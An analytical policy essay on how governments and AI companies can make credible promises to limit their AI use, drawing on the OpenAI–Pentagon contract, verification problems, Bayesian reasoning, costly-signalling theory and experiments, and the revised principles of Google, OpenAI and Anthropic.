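# How states and AI companies can make limits on their AI use credible to those who distrust them

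## When is a promise about AI use believable?

Governments and companies that build or buy artificial intelligence (AI) often announce limits on how they will use it. A state may say that humans will always make the decision to fire a nuclear weapon. A company may say that its models will not aim weapons on their own or help a government watch its citizens. These are promises of restraint, meaning promises not to use AI in ways that the actor could and that others fear. They matter most to skeptics, outsiders who assume that the actor may be lying or may change course. A skeptic can be a rival state, a citizen, a customer or a competing company. Skeptics usually cannot inspect a classified network or a company's servers, so they need some other reason to believe the promise.

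A promise OpenAI made in early 2026 gives a sense of how much a skeptic would have to find out. On February 27 the company, which makes ChatGPT, announced a deal to run its models on classified systems of the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War). Talks between the Pentagon and a rival developer, Anthropic, had just collapsed. Anthropic said this was because it could not get bans on mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons into the contract. After days of criticism, OpenAI published an extra clause that bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. A companion clause covers personal data that the government buys from commercial sellers. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI added that it would run the models only in the cloud, with its own safety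 filters and security-cleared staff, and that it could therefore check for itself that nobody crossed its red lines.

An American who trusts neither party would first have trouble finding out what the contract says, because OpenAI released only excerpts. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) quoted a former Justice Department lawyer, Alan Rozenshtein, who thought that only releasing the contract could settle the matter. (The Intercept is suing OpenAI over copyright, so it is hardly a neutral party.) Its reporter Sam Biddle later sued for and obtained more than 400 pages of Pentagon contract papers, many of them heavily redacted (Biddle, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, 2026). One document contained a clause asking OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates". A government lawyer confirmed that this was the signed version,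 then withdrew the confirmation within hours. OpenAI called it a draft whose wording it had rejected, although the request had covered only final documents, according to Biddle's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). The disputed version dates from early February, before the surveillance clause existed. Still, a skeptic who had gone to court would not have known which wording was in force.

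The clause's wording is another difficulty, because it bans "intentional" surveillance and leaves "surveillance" undefined. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, then the US Director of National Intelligence, whether the National Security Agency collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered "No, sir", and then "Not wittingly". Documents that Edward Snowden leaked a few months later showed that the agency did so routinely. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, told The Intercept that he doubted the Pentagon would consider it surveillance if a language model compiled dossiers on citizens from government and commercial databases. Carson is not a neutral source, since he co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, but his point about definitions holds regardless.

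### Four claims inside one promise

Even if the contract were public and defined every term, the promise would still combine several claims about the world, each of which needs its own kind of evidence.

Whether a promise is believable depends partly on what the actor intends. Two actors matter here, since OpenAI wrote the promise and the Pentagon has to keep it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly told staff that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth would hold ultimate authority over how the Pentagon uses the contract. Intentions leave little evidence, and even an accurate judgment of them becomes outdated when someone else takes the job.

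Some promises rest on a claim about what a system can do. OpenAI's case on autonomous weapons does so in part. The company argues that a model that runs only in data centres cannot power a fully autonomous drone because it is not on board. No similar argument works for surveillance, because sifting phone records or location data runs well in a data centre, and a model that can summarise foreign intelligence can also summarise a citizen's emails. A skeptic judging a promise about surveillance should therefore assume that the system is capable and ask about something other than capability.

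Even the company that made an AI system may not know how it is used. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) describes an April 2026 court filing in which Anthropic stated that once the Pentagon deploys its models, the company has no visibility into them and no "kill switch". This supports Anthropic's challenge to the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk, because a company that cannot see or stop its model cannot meddle in an operation. But the same statement should alarm citizens who hoped that Anthropic would notice a breach of its ban on mass surveillance.

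A commitment is verifiable if a skeptic can tell whether it has been kept without relying on the promiser's word. OpenAI says its arrangement is different because it can monitor how its AI is used. It may be able to, but a citizen would still have to rely on OpenAI's report of what it saw, so the surveillance clause is not yet verifiable.

The last claim is that no hidden system exists. OpenAI never made this claim and could not have, since it can speak only for its own models. The Pentagon signed similar development deals with Anthropic, Google and xAI in July 2025, and it could also run a model whose weights anyone can download. Checking OpenAI's systems is therefore enough for someone who objects to OpenAI's part in surveillance, but not for someone who objects to being watched, because the Pentagon could watch them using another model.

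A state's claim that no team anywhere is doing a particular kind of work is the hardest of the four to support. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) contrasts it with a claim to have some AI capability, which a state can support by demonstrating the capability. Inspectors can enter a declared building, question the staff and read the logs, but they do not know where to look for an undeclared one. An honest state cannot help them, because there is nothing to find. Each site it opens rules out only that location. Publishing its laws does not settle the matter either, since secret orders could override them.

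Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, break the problem down further for projects that use thousands of AI chips for months. A verifier has to confirm that declared uses were what the actor said they were, that no chips in known data centres did unreported work, and that there are no secret data centres or scattered stocks of chips. Known data centres are easier to check, because the verifier can count the chips in a building and ask what all of them were doing. Harack and colleagues similarly argue that a country's computing power is finite, so the more of it the state accounts for, the less remains for forbidden uses. They acknowledge that secret chip production would undermine this accounting. A surveillance programme that needs only a few hundred chips would also fall below the scale that Baker and colleagues consider.

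Even with decades of practice, nuclear inspectors often cannot yet confirm that a state has no undeclared material. For 2024, the International Atomic Energy Agency counted 137 states that had accepted both its standard safeguards and an extra protocol giving it wider access. It concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of them. For 61 others, it could conclude this only about declared material, because it was still evaluating whether they had undeclared material. A 2026 statement from the EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service, also puts the number at 75, with 63 evaluations unfinished.

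### What counts as evidence

Skeptics therefore have to decide how much weight to give partial evidence. The CIA's *Bayes Theorem for Analysis* treats evidence as diagnostic when its probability differs depending on which hypothesis is true. By this standard, evidence supports a promise about AI use only to the extent that a restrained actor is more likely to produce it than an unrestrained one.

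Suppose a skeptic knows that 40 of 100 actors are restrained in their AI use, but not which ones. The skeptic's belief that any one of them is restrained starts at 40%. Pledges are easy and pleasant to make, so 90% of the restrained actors publish one (36 actors), as do 80% of the unrestrained (48 actors). Of the 84 that pledged, 36 are restrained, so a pledge raises the skeptic's belief that an actor is restrained from 40% to only about 43%.

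Then suppose there is some act that 60% of restrained actors would perform and only 10% of unrestrained ones, say because it would wreck the plans of anyone with something to hide. That makes 24 restrained actors and 6 unrestrained, and belief rises to 24 out of 30, or 80%. The general rule uses odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

odds after = odds before × (chance that a restrained actor produces the evidence ÷ chance that an unrestrained actor does)

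For the pledge the fraction in brackets, called the likelihood ratio, is 1.125. For the act it is 6.

| Evidence | Belief after seeing it, from 40% | Belief after seeing it, from 5% | Belief if it never comes, from 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge (90% against 80%) | 43% | 6% | 25% |
| Act (60% against 10%) | 80% | 24% | 23% |

As the last column shows, a skeptic learns more when an actor refuses to make an easy pledge than when it makes one, since refusal lowers the skeptic's belief from 40% to 25%. Failing to perform the act also lowers belief sharply, although four in ten restrained actors never perform it. Some of them may be unable to, or may have good reasons not to, but they will look guilty anyway.

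How believable a promise is also depends on what the observer thought beforehand. A rival state that starts out seeing a 5% chance that the actor is restrained would raise its estimate only to 24% after the same act that brought a more open-minded observer to 80%. To reach 80%, it would need evidence 76 times likelier to come from a restrained actor than from an unrestrained one, and little that a government could voluntarily show would come near that. Repeating a pledge would not be enough, because an actor willing to make a false pledge once will make it ten times. Ten pledges would add up if each were independent evidence, but each one after the first is almost as likely to come from an unrestrained actor as from a restrained one.

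The test also has to match the claim. If an actor hands over a tamper-proof record of everything its main data centre ran, that is strong evidence of how that data centre was used but almost no evidence about whether a second, secret one exists, because an actor with a secret site could hand over the same record. Checking for a secret site requires a search, and finding nothing is stronger evidence when the search was more likely to detect a site. Suppose an observer initially thinks there is a 40% chance that no hidden site exists. If a search with a 90% chance of detecting one finds nothing, that figure should rise to 87%. If the search had only a 30% chance of detecting one, it should rise to 49%.

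In real cases nobody knows these percentages. Most disagreements about whether a promise is credible are about one of them, usually how often an unrestrained actor would do the same thing. That percentage can also rise, because once an act is known to persuade people, actors with something to hide have a reason to find an easier way to imitate it.

### Why good evidence is scarce

Shortly before the 2024 US election, Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, wrote *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*. The essay takes the perspective of the actor who wants to be believed. He defines credibly signalling benignness as demonstrating that an AI system, or the organisation behind it, is not a significant danger to third parties. Outsiders should have high confidence that the organisation will not cause a catastrophe by accident,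 help others cause one, or let thieves take its technology and cause one. They should be equally confident that its statements about its risk testing, and about how people use its systems, are complete and accurate. They should also be confident that it has no current plan to harm others, and that they would see a change of plan early enough to react.

This is broader than restraint because it also covers accidents and theft. The early-warning requirement is the valuable part for skeptics, who worry about next year as much as today. Brundage also recognizes that clearing individual projects is not enough. He argues that competing governments and militaries will stay under suspicion, whatever they prove about known projects, unless there is some way to rule out large secret ones.

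He names two obstacles. The first is that AI is a general-purpose technology, so the same system can serve harmless or harmful ends, and inspecting it does not reveal which. Volkswagen was able to cheat on emissions even though cars do far fewer things. The second is that the information needed to prove good behaviour may compromise security, privacy or intellectual property, a trade-off also found in arms control. Both obstacles apply to the Pentagon promise. Inspecting the model would not show what analysts ask it to do, and the logs that would show this are classified.

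An actor cannot prove to others what it has not established for itself, a problem that Brundage mostly leaves aside. If Anthropic cannot see how the Pentagon uses its model, it cannot tell citizens, however open it is.

Brundage is still fairly hopeful. AI needs inputs that outsiders can track, such as chips, and many of its possible harms involve something physical, such as a weapon. People also respond to incentives, so he proposes paying whistleblowers anywhere in the world who expose false claims. He expects that some actors will decline to prove anything even when they could. A military may want to look dangerous to deter others, or may find that binding itself gives up too much flexibility. Such actors are among the restrained ones in the numerical example who never perform the persuasive act.

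Actors that want to persuade others can use several instruments. Published principles state what an actor's AI will and will not do, and are easy to write. Contracts turn some of those statements into obligations that the other party can choose to enforce. Transparency reports give the actor's own account of what it has done. In an audit, an outsider examines the evidence and vouches for it, ideally without publishing all of it. Hardware checks use chips and data-centre equipment to record what actually ran, and Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that cryptographic methods could let a rival confirm the result without seeing the underlying data. Costly signals are acts that an actor with bad intentions would lose too much by copying. Researchers at CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, caution that the openness such signals require can conflict with privacy and security.

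## What makes a costly signal informative?

Pledges prove little because they are cheap talk, meaning they are as easy to make when false as when true. A costly signal is more informative only if its burden deters dishonest actors more than honest ones. A large burden doesn't guarantee this, since some burdens deter honest actors first.

### From job applicants to rival states

The economist Michael Spence gave the idea its standard form in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). In his model, employers can see an applicant's education but not their productivity. Spence assumed that education does not raise productivity, but employers can still learn from it because more productive people find it easier to acquire. In his example, less productive workers are worth 1 to an employer and more productive ones are worth 2. Each unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive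 ones 0.5. If employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units and 1 to everyone else, more productive workers will get 1.5 units, because they spend 0.75 to earn an extra 1. Less productive workers would have to spend 1.5 for the same raise, so they get no education. Employers are then right to treat education as a sign of productivity.

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling wrote about people who gain by limiting their own choices. He imagined a buyer who thinks a house is worth $20,000 but wants to pay $16,000. The seller has no reason to believe the buyer won't go higher. But if the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, and will forfeit $5,000 by paying more than $16,000, then going even a dollar higher would cost the buyer more than the house is worth. The bet costs nothing as long as the buyer pays no more than $16,000.

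The political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished signals from indices in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). A signal is a word or gesture whose meaning rests on convention, such as a diplomatic note, so a liar can send it as easily as anyone else. An index is behaviour that observers believe is tied to what the actor can do or wants to do, and that is therefore harder to fake. In these terms, a government's promise to run no large AI projects is a signal, and the electricity its data centres draw is an index. An actor that knows which indices others are watching can still try to manipulate them.

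*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two kinds of costly signal. Leaders can sink costs by spending now, for instance by mobilising troops, or tie their hands by arranging to suffer later if they don't follow through. For tying hands, Fearon had in mind audience costs, the penalties voters impose on a leader who backs down in public. In his models, leaders who send either kind of signal never bluff.

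Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that Fearon's two kinds of cost differ both in when the actor incurs them and in whether they depend on what the actor does later. Separating these differences gives four kinds of cost. The last column of the table below gives AI examples from *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a study by CSET, the Georgetown policy centre.

| Kind of cost | When the actor pays | Does keeping the promise change the bill? | Example for AI |
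|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now | No | Building facilities to test AI systems |
| Reducible | Now | Yes, keeping it earns some of the money back | Investing in models whose workings people can interpret |
| Installment | Later | No | Years of accounting for the AI chips in data centres |
| Tied-hands | Later | Yes, only breaking it costs anything | Publicly pledging to test models |

Real signals usually mix these types of cost. When the United States keeps nuclear weapons at an ally's air base, building the storage is a sunk cost, while guarding and staffing it is an installment cost, which Quek puts at roughly $260 million a year for one base. Installments look less reliable than money already spent because an actor can stop paying them. But this helps a skeptic who worries that the actor's intentions will change, since a missed payment may be the first visible sign that they have.

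### When a cost separates honest actors from dishonest ones

Suppose a company can persuade customers to trust it with their data by performing a costly act. Being trusted is worth 10 units to a restrained company but only 6 to an unrestrained one, which expects customers to leave once they learn what it does. If the act costs 8, the restrained company gains 2 by performing it, while the unrestrained company would lose 2 and so does not perform it. Anyone who sees the act can therefore conclude that the company is restrained. Economists call this outcome a separating equilibrium, and any cost between 6 and 10 produces it here. At a cost of 5 both companies would perform the act, and at 11 neither would.

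Now suppose that trust is worth 12 to the unrestrained company, because it can keep its customers and also sell their data to the police. Only a cost above 12 would deter it, but the restrained company will not pay more than 10, so no up-front cost would deter only the unrestrained company. Raising the cost from 8 to 11 makes matters worse, because only the unrestrained company would still pay. A skeptic who understood this would treat the payment as a bad sign.

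A signal can be informative when it costs restrained and unrestrained companies different amounts, as in Spence's model. Suppose that opening its records to auditors costs any company 8 in staff time and inconvenience. An unrestrained company would also have to give up police contracts worth 7, because the auditors would find them. If the trust gained is worth 12, a restrained company benefits from opening its records, but an unrestrained one would face a total cost of 15 and so keeps them closed.

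The other way out is Schelling's. The company signs a contract under which it owes 30 if it misuses the data. A restrained company expects to pay nothing. An unrestrained company expects to pay 30 multiplied by its chance of getting caught. If that chance is 50%, the expected penalty is 15 and the false promise is not worth making. If it is 20%, the expected penalty is only 6, and the company can sign with a clear view of its profits. The general condition is:

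chance of detection × penalty > what trust is worth to an unrestrained actor

With a 20% chance of detection, the penalty would have to exceed 60. Heavy penalties can also deter restrained companies, because auditors and courts make mistakes. If a restrained company had a 20% chance of being wrongly found in breach, a penalty of 60 would cost it 12 on average. It would refuse to sign, and customers would mistake it for a company with something to hide. Tying hands therefore depends on whether outsiders can tell a kept promise from a broken one.

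### Why restraint is harder to show than resolve

Most research on costly signals concerns threats. A state that threatens war over an island wants its rival to believe that it cares a great deal about the island. A bluffing state cares less, so it generally has less to gain from being believed. Promises of restraint often reverse this pattern, because the state that gains most from being trusted may be the one that plans to exploit the trust. In that case, no up-front sacrifice can show that a promise is sincere.

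Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, adds several reasons why restraint is harder to show credibly than a willingness to fight. A signal must be costly to a dishonest sender, but ideally it costs an honest one nothing, and many threats meet both conditions. A leader who means to fight can make the strongest possible public threat because they will never face the penalty for backing down. Fearon argued that a half-hearted threat may even reveal weakness, since a resolved leader would have gone further.

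Yoder finds few comparable signals of restraint. The usual suggestions are to cut forces, pass up easy expansion, sign arms-control agreements or buy only defensive weapons. Most of these leave an honest state more exposed to third parties, and sometimes to the rival it is trying to reassure. An arms-control agreement also has to favour the rival to be convincing, because an aggressive state would sign one that improved its own position. A state that gave up AI for choosing targets would face the same problem, because if the technology works, giving it up weakens the state's defence as well as its attack.

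Voters do little to make promises of restraint credible. They often care about looking tough, and may not punish a leader who breaks such a promise to an adversary. Even when a promise binds one leader, it may not bind the next. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) describes how Muammar Gaddafi sought and received American assurances in 2003 that Washington would not press for regime change, and then dismantled Libya's nuclear programme. In 2011 the United States intervened militarily against his government.

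A rising state has good reason to behave well while others are still strong enough to stop it, so they learn little about its intentions from its good behavior. In the early 2000s China had done little to challenge the international order, but American observers knew that a hostile China would also have kept quiet while its economy grew. By contrast, a rising state that shows it is willing to fight today will probably be more willing when it is stronger. Good behavior by a young AI company that still needs goodwill is hard to interpret for the same reason, and the extreme case would be a state on its way to an overwhelming lead in AI.

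Outsiders may also misjudge the motive for an act of restraint. A police force that stops using facial recognition may care about privacy, or it may have found that the software did not work. States with hostile aims have an incentive to exploit this ambiguity by presenting cooperation on minor matters as proof of general goodwill.

Yoder does not rule out reassurance, and the political scientist Andrew Kydd has modeled how even deeply distrustful rivals could achieve it. Yoder and Haynes (2020) explain Kydd's model with simple numbers in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*. Two states each choose whether to cooperate or defect, then choose again with more at stake. Neither knows whether the other is benign or hostile. Both types get 0 from mutual defection and −1 from cooperating with a state that defects. A benign state gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 1 from exploiting its partner.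 A hostile state gets 1 from mutual cooperation and 2 from exploiting its partner.

A hostile state might cooperate in the first round as a trick. Whatever its partner does, this costs it 1 unit of first-round payoff compared with defecting. In return it can win 2 in the second round, but only if the partner turns out to be benign and falls for it. If the first round is trivial, the trick is worth trying. If the first round is too important, even benign states will not risk it. Let *t* be each side's initial belief that the other is benign, with *t* below one half, and let *s* be the importance of the first round as a fraction of the second. With these payoffs, benign states cooperate at once and hostile ones do not when:

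2*t* ≤ *s* ≤ 2*t* ÷ (1 − 2*t*)

If each side sees a 20% chance that the other is benign, the first round has to matter between 40% and 67% as much as the second. If the chance is 5%, the range is 10% to 11%. So Kydd is right that a suitable first step always exists, however low the trust, but at very low trust the two sides would need to measure the stakes more precisely than any real government can. A rival would learn nothing from inspecting an unimportant site, and few states would begin by opening their most sensitive one.

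When Yoder and Haynes had people play the game in a laboratory, the mechanism worked, but more weakly than the theory predicts. Cooperation was most reassuring at moderate stakes, as predicted, but even then players remained quite unsure of each other, and pairs of benign players often ended up competing. Low initial trust also made cooperation much harder, although in theory a smaller first step should have made up for it.

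### How people react to costly signals

Experiments suggest that observers often don't understand what a cost implies, although the theory assumes they do. Quek (2016), in *Are Costly Signals More Credible?*, randomly made some players in a game more determined than others and let both groups pay to back up a threat. The determined players paid more often, so a payment was informative, but the players who received threats were as likely to give way without a payment as with one. About half (51% online, 56% in a laboratory at MIT) gave way to threats that had cost nothing.

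Quek's later study tested all four kinds of cost on 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Each participant read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z left a disputed territory, and that the threat carried a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 was extremely costly. They then rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 to 6. The average ratings were:

| Kind of cost | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
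|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Tied-hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |

High costs made threats more believable, though the gain from installment costs was small enough that it could have been due to chance. Low costs helped only when whoever made the threat could recover them by carrying it out. A company could do something similar by depositing a bond that it gets back only if auditors find that it kept its promise.

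Comparisons between the rows are less reliable than they look. The four threats in the "no cost" column differ only in wording, yet their ratings range from 3.11 to 4.45. That gap is larger than the effect of a high cost in three of the four rows. The study also concerns threats, so it supports conclusions about promises of restraint only by analogy.

People can also put too much trust in costly signals. In Bradley's *Real-effort and Communication* (2024), participants made promises that took more or less effort to send. Recipients trusted the more laborious promises more often, but the people who sent them were not significantly more trustworthy. Together with Quek's earlier result, this means observers may overlook a costly signal that is informative and reward one that is not. Skeptics would do better to judge a signal by how costly it would have been for a liar to send than by how impressive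 the sacrifice looks.

The experiments on promises of restraint deal mostly with track records. In March 2018 Cebul and colleagues asked 1,028 Americans to advise on an imaginary crisis in 2025, in which China demands that the United States recognise its claim to the Senkaku (Diaoyu) Islands, which Japan administers, and says it wants peaceful relations. Some respondents read that China had kept a five-year-old deal with Vietnam over other islands, and others that it had since pressed Vietnam for more. The researchers also varied which side was militarily stronger in the region.

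A good record made China's assurance more believable by about 0.35 points on a five-point scale, and Chinese military superiority made it less believable by about 0.21. Superiority also made China's threat more believable, by 0.45 points, while the record had no clear effect on whether people believed the threat. This suggests that powerful actors can become more trustworthy without looking weaker. But the effects were modest, and everything the researchers measured, including respondents' politics and education, explained about 5% of the variation in how much they believed the assurance.

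In this comparison, a China that pressed Vietnam for more had both broken its word and behaved more aggressively, so respondents may have reacted to the aggression. Takei (2025) tried to separate the two in *International Reputation Costs and Assurances*. In May 2024, Takei told 1,515 American adults that either China or Japan had announced a massive military build-up, and told half of them that it could also count as breaking an earlier commitment to peace. For China, this additional information lowered by 18 percentage points the share of respondents who thought they would believe its future commitments. For Japan the drop was 5 points, which could be chance, although a finer four-point measure showed a small loss of credibility.

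Americans judged a rival's broken promise more harshly than an ally's. If that holds generally, the audience most likely to punish a state for breaking an AI promise is the one that trusted it least to begin with and has the least cooperation to withdraw. Learning about the broken commitment also did not significantly reduce respondents' willingness to work with either government. A state that expects to lose some credibility but no cooperation is only weakly constrained by its promise.

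Evidence is mixed on whether citizens punish their leaders for breaking a promise to stay out of a conflict. Levy and colleagues found in 2015 that Americans disapproved of a president who did so, but Takei and a co-author could not reproduce the result in 2023. According to *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* (2026), such a penalty can also work as a signal only if people in the other country recognise that it exists.

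### Costly signals about AI

The AI examples in *Decoding Intentions* look less persuasive when judged by whether the cost would deter a company that doesn't intend to restrain itself. A company that plans to sell surveillance tools also wants good test facilities and interpretable models, because both make its products more reliable, so paying for them does little to distinguish a restrained company. Accounting for chips for years is a better signal, mainly because the accounts could expose a forbidden project and less because of the expense.

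The CSET study looks at three cases: how major powers signal their intentions about military AI and autonomous weapons, how the US government promotes "democratic AI" (AI that respects human rights, civil liberties and privacy), and how companies release large language models. In the third case, it contrasts OpenAI, whose published account of GPT-4's risks was overshadowed by the race that ChatGPT had set off, with Anthropic, which had held back its chatbot Claude until a rival released something comparable. Helen Toner, one of the study's authors, sat on OpenAI's board at the time.

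Not all of these practices have lasted. Anthropic stopped waiting for others to go first, and in March 2024 it advertised Claude 3 Opus as better than its competitors on most common tests. The revenue it gave up by waiting was a sunk cost, which may have been good evidence of its intentions in 2022 but did not bind it afterwards. President Biden put much of the "democratic AI" agenda into an executive order in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. The United States also published a declaration on responsible military use of AI in February 2023, which is not legally binding. More than 50 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not.

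CSET also warns that others may misread a signal or see one that nobody meant to send. Talk of democratic AI, for example, can alienate partners who do not share those values and invite charges of hypocrisy at home. Companies and governments may also count costs differently. CSET recommends that officials rehearse signals in crisis simulations and discuss them with rivals as well as allies, so that each side knows how the other would interpret an act. Even two parties to the same contract talks can disagree about what an act means. Anthropic's loss of Pentagon business over its two bans may look to citizens like a costly signal of restraint, but the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk.

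## How much do AI companies' published principles prove?

Publishing principles is the easiest way for an AI company to signal restraint. Several companies published limits years ago and later found that keeping them could mean losing a contract or a lead over competitors. Their responses are better evidence of how reliable such promises are than the wording of the principles.

### Google's list of things it would not build

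In April 2018 thousands of Google employees asked their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel Project Maven, in which the company's AI analysed drone footage for the US military. Dozens resigned the next month, as Kelleher reported in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (2018). In June Google published seven principles for AI and said it would not pursue technology likely to cause overall harm, weapons, surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms", or technology whose purpose broke widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Google called the principles "concrete standards" but also promised "a willingness to adapt".

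Peter Asaro, an academic who had campaigned against Google's military work, called Google's weapons pledge "really strong". He was less impressed by its surveillance pledge, because standards for surveillance vary so much between countries. "Who and what dictates the norm?" he asked in Stanford CIS's *Google just released a set of ethical principles*.

Google's list of promises was still online on January 30, 2025, according to an Internet Archive copy cited in *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (Tiku and De Vynck, 2025). It was gone by February 4. In *Responsible AI*, the post announcing Google's new principles, two executives wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology and that democracies should lead in a global competition over it. They did not mention the list. When AFP asked about the missing promises, a spokesperson referred the news agency to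 the same post (Fortune, 2025).

Google now says it will stay consistent with international law and human rights, and will weigh whether benefits "substantially outweigh potential risks". Part of this was in the old list, but that list also ruled out weapons outright. An outsider who learned that Google was building a weapon could have said that it had broken its word. Under the new text, Google itself judges whether the benefits justify the risks, so the outsider could only say that it had judged badly. Five months after the change, Google signed one of the Pentagon development deals of July 2025.

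### OpenAI's ban on military use

On January 10, 2024, OpenAI removed "military and warfare" from the list of forbidden uses in its usage policies but kept a ban on using its models to develop or use weapons. It said the rewrite was meant to make the rules clearer. After The Intercept noticed the change two days later, OpenAI explained that it wanted to allow some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools. In June 2025 it won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and the classified deal followed in February 2026.

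OpenAI's old ban on military use was easier to apply than most, because anyone can tell whether a customer is an army. But it was a rule for customers that OpenAI could choose not to enforce, and outsiders had no customer list to check it against.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 concerns building AI more than using it, but it is the best-documented case of a company limiting itself and then changing its mind. Anthropic (2023) sorted models into "AI Safety Levels" by how much catastrophic harm they could enable, and set security and testing requirements for each level. The company promised to pause if its models advanced faster than its ability to meet those requirements. It would test for dangerous abilities every three months, and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training effort that also counts better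 methods. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Anthropic called the pause commitment perhaps "the most notable aspect" of the policy in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the British government.

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy allowed the company to loosen its limits only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state racing towards catastrophe. The second, in October 2024, contained a much wider exception. As Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the same danger thresholds without equivalent protection. This exception was in a footnote, while the summary at the front of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) still described "a public commitment not to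 train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. The promise had depended on competitors for 16 months before most people noticed.

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic removed its commitment to pause. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace. Anthropic (2026) also cited a political climate hostile to regulation and the difficulty of telling when a model has crossed a threshold. For example, its models had passed most of the quick biology tests, so the tests could not show that the models were safe, though the results did not prove them dangerous either. According to Semafor, one board member wrote of avoiding "tying [ourselves] to the mast", whereas Schelling's house buyer binds himself on purpose to make his limit credible.

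Anthropic still promises to delay if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead, or strong evidence that every competitor near the frontier has strong safeguards. It concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition holds. Its policy contains no promise to delay when competitors are close behind and at least one of them lacks strong safeguards.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word. The company says that the situation it fears, in which it would have to pause alone, had not yet arisen, so strictly speaking it withdrew the promise before it applied. This distinction matters less to a skeptic than it may seem to, because a promise that lapses shortly before it would burden the company gives no protection in the one situation it was written for.

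Williams and Freund point out that the old policy also gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive obligations. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) announced that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not reached a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". The rewrite replaced that threshold with a higher one. To its credit, Anthropic published a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway.

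### OpenAI's Model Spec

A model specification is a developer's published description of how its model should behave. It is easier to check than the other documents here, because anyone with an account can ask the model a question and compare the answer with the text. When OpenAI published an earlier version of its Model Spec, it said it meant to cover every reason its models should refuse a request, so a refusal for any other reason would be a discrepancy that outsiders could find.

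On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found the "red line" principles unchanged but one rule weakened. Users can now override the instruction to control and communicate side effects, which was previously at the top level, where no user could override it.

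Outside tests can still prove less than one would hope. 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese account of a Reuters story, reports that OpenAI said its current models do not yet fully reflect the updated Model Spec. That is honest, but it means that a tester who catches a model breaking the rules has found something the company already admitted in general terms. Testers can also reach only the public models, not those that run on the Pentagon's classified systems. The Model Spec is also a set of rules that OpenAI writes for its models, so it would constrain OpenAI's own use of AI only to the extent that the models refused OpenAI's requests.

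### What makes a principle informative

| Promise | In force | Notice before the change | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google will not build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates accepted norms | June 2018 to February 2025 | None | Google weighs benefits against risks |
| OpenAI's models are off limits for "military and warfare" | Until January 2024 | None | A ban on developing or using weapons |
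| Anthropic will pause if its safeguards fall behind | September 2023 to February 2026 | None | Delay only if far ahead, or if all close competitors are careful |

These cases are not a random sample, since journalists write about the promises that companies drop. They do show what the promises lacked.

A promise has to be specific enough to check. Google's pledge on weapons came closer to this than its pledge on surveillance, and Anthropic's testing schedule came closer still. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late. It could identify the delay because the policy set an exact deadline. It then lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, saying that rushing made the tests worse.

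Precision helps less when the company also defines the terms. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) object in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI developers have taken over decisions about acceptable risk that democratic institutions used to make for technologies such as nuclear power. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* contains a small example. The company must get an outside review of a heavily redacted risk report if it judges that its models have crossed a threshold for automating AI research. The July 2026 version specifies that a model does not cross this threshold if overall AI progress is steady or slowing, even if AI tools are making progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be. One argument for this is that the threshold is meant to catch runaway acceleration, but Anthropic still decides when its own review is due.

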